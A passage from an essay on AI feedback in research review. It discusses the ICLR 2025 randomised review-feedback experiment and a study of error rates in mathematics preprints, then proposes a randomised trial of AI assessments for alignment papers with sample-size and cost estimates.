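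A weekly digest scores safety papers out of ten, which can help readers decide what to open first but doesn't tell authors what specifically to correct. RoastMyPost, which uses language models to check blog and forum posts, is closer to a reviewer because it comments on the text. It could be useful for alignment research that appears on forums and never reaches a journal, though its comments improve a post only if the author acts on them.

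### Better reviews at ICLR

Most evidence that machine feedback changes research has no comparison group. Every paper that reached full review at AAAI-26 received an AI review, and the NeurIPS authors who rewrote their checklist answers had all volunteered. ICLR 2025, however, ran a randomised experiment, which the Alignment Journal cites as inspiration for its idea of commenting on draft reviews.

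A system based on language models checked more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for vague comments, criticisms already addressed in the paper, and unprofessional language. It sent private suggestions to reviewers before the authors saw the reviews, and reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews. Together they adopted more than 12,000 suggestions, or two to three per revised review. Blinded evaluators preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Reviewers in the feedback group also wrote longer and more substantive comments in later discussion with authors. Acceptance outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups.

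The 89% applies only to reviews that someone chose to revise. If the other 73.4% of reviews stayed the same, the average review improved much less than the 89% suggests. The increase in discussion length is stronger evidence of an effect because it comes from a comparison between randomly assigned groups, but length is a poor measure of quality.

The result on acceptance is harder to interpret, because a conference's decisions can improve without changing its acceptance rate. For example, better reviews might lead it to reject 100 weak papers it would have accepted and accept 100 strong papers it would have rejected. Any effect would also be diluted, since most reviewers changed nothing and each decision draws on several reviews.

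The experiment measured the reviews but didn't measure whether the papers improved. A clearer review might prompt an author to run a missing control experiment, or only to write a longer reply. Researchers could still investigate this with the original random assignment by having experts compare the final versions of papers whose reviewers received feedback with those whose reviewers did not.

### Fewer errors in mathematics preprints

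In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports a sharp fall in errors in recent papers. He and his colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples. They then classified each verified counterexample by severity. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

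| Result of the search | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.67%) | 83 (60.58%) |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the wording has a gap | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 200 (30.49%) | 22 (16.06%) |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.95%) | 2 (1.46%) |
| Total | 656 | 137 |

The later group has two major errors, so the 95% interval for its rate of major errors runs from about 0.4% to 5.2%. If the true rate had not changed, the later group would have this few of the 41 major errors only about 2% of the time. The rise in papers with no counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is much too large to be chance.

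Gehrunger's preferred explanation is that some authors now check their drafts with AI and fix what it finds, which matches what colleagues have told him. He also suggests that recent papers contain more arguments written by AI, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in them. In the later period, more than a quarter of arXiv papers began to acknowledge AI use. Both changes would lower the number of errors the model reports, but only the first would make the papers more reliable.

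Two months of papers may also cover a different mix of mathematical areas from the previous nineteen, and theorems in some areas are easier to test with explicit examples. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes because they may all have changed at once. Comparing recent authors who used AI with those who didn't would not solve the problem, since authors who check their drafts may have been more careful to begin with.

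Even if AI checks caused the whole fall, the true error rate probably fell by less than the reported rate. In a hypothetical example, 10% of papers contain a major error and a model can find 60% of these errors, so it flags 6% of papers. Three quarters of authors then start using the same model and fix everything it finds. The reported rate drops to 1.5%, but the errors that the model can't find remain in 4% of papers. The true rate therefore falls from 10% to 5.5%, a 45% reduction, while the reported rate falls by 75%.

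### A randomised trial for alignment papers

The economist Joshua Gans proposed in 2026 to randomise who sees an AI assessment. A trial on alignment papers could use the same idea. The organisers would recruit authors who had posted a preprint but not yet submitted it to a journal or conference, have a model assess every paper, and seal the reports. A lottery would then assign each paper to one of three arms:

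- The authors see the report and have eight weeks to revise the paper.
- The reviewers see the report after writing their own, as the Alignment Journal plans, and the authors receive only the reviews.
- Nobody sees the report until the trial ends.

Authors in all three arms would receive the same ordinary reporting checklist and the same eight weeks, so that everyone had a reason to revise. Papers in the second arm would go through review first, so the organisers would also need to arrange ordinary reviews for a comparison group. A smaller trial could leave out the second arm and test only whether showing authors a report improves their papers.

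If the trial assesses every paper, including those whose authors won't see the report, it starts with a fixed list of suspected problems. Experts can confirm which are real and count how many remain in each final version. In the papers whose authors didn't see the report, this shows how many problems authors fix without it.

The main outcome should be an expert judgement of the final paper's soundness. Two experts who had not seen the model's report could score each paper and list its serious flaws. If the organisers used the same model to score the final papers, authors who had seen its report would have an advantage, as in the mathematics example.

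They should also record what the authors changed. If the invented jailbreak team learned from a report that all 100 prompts used the same trick, it could test other kinds of prompt, which would improve the evidence. It could narrow its abstract to role-play prompts, which would correct the claim. Or it could only add a sentence to its limitations section, which would improve the disclosure but leave the overstatement in the abstract.

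Authors would know whether they had seen a report, but the experts should not, so the organisers would remove change logs, acknowledgements and replies to comments before sending out the papers. They would also assign each research group to a single arm, because colleagues in different arms could share what they had learned.

### How many papers would the trial need?

For an average score, the number of papers per arm is about

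n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a yes-or-no outcome, p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) replaces 2σ², where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two arms. The rates and scores in this table are illustrative, except the 6%, which is close to the rate in the earlier mathematics papers.

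| Outcome | Without the report | With the report | Papers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average soundness score, standard deviation 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | About 140 |
| Papers with a serious flaw | 40% | 25% | About 150 |
| Papers with a serious flaw | 40% | 30% | About 350 |
| Papers with a major mathematical error | 6% | 3% | About 750 |

These numbers are for independent papers, so assigning whole research groups to each arm would raise them somewhat. A two-arm trial based on the soundness score would need at least 280 papers, equal to about 7% of the Claude-read database. The Alignment Journal has only four papers under review, so it would need to work with conferences and workshops or recruit preprint authors directly.

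Expert time would be the main cost. Under an example payment scheme from the Alignment Journal, a reviewer who delivers a standard review of a 20-page paper a week early earns $600. Two such reviews for each of 280 papers would cost about $336,000, while AI reports at $30 to $50 each would cost $8,400 to $14,000. Experts could also score the original preprints, which would make the comparison more precise. If the first and final scores had a correlation of 0.6, the trial would need about 180 papers instead of 280, but the experts would have to read two versions of each.

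Authors who don't see the trial's report can still ask a public model for one. A ban would be hard to enforce and would make the trial less realistic, since many alignment researchers already use AI heavily. Without a ban, the trial would measure what the report adds to the authors' usual checks. If half the authors in the comparison group got equally good advice elsewhere, the difference between the groups would halve, and the trial would need four times as many papers to detect it.

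The organisers should therefore ask all authors which tools they used and run a pilot with perhaps 30 papers before choosing the final sample size. The pilot could show how often authors act on the reports, how much the experts disagree, and how many authors in the comparison group had already asked a model for advice. It would be too small to show whether the reports improve papers.
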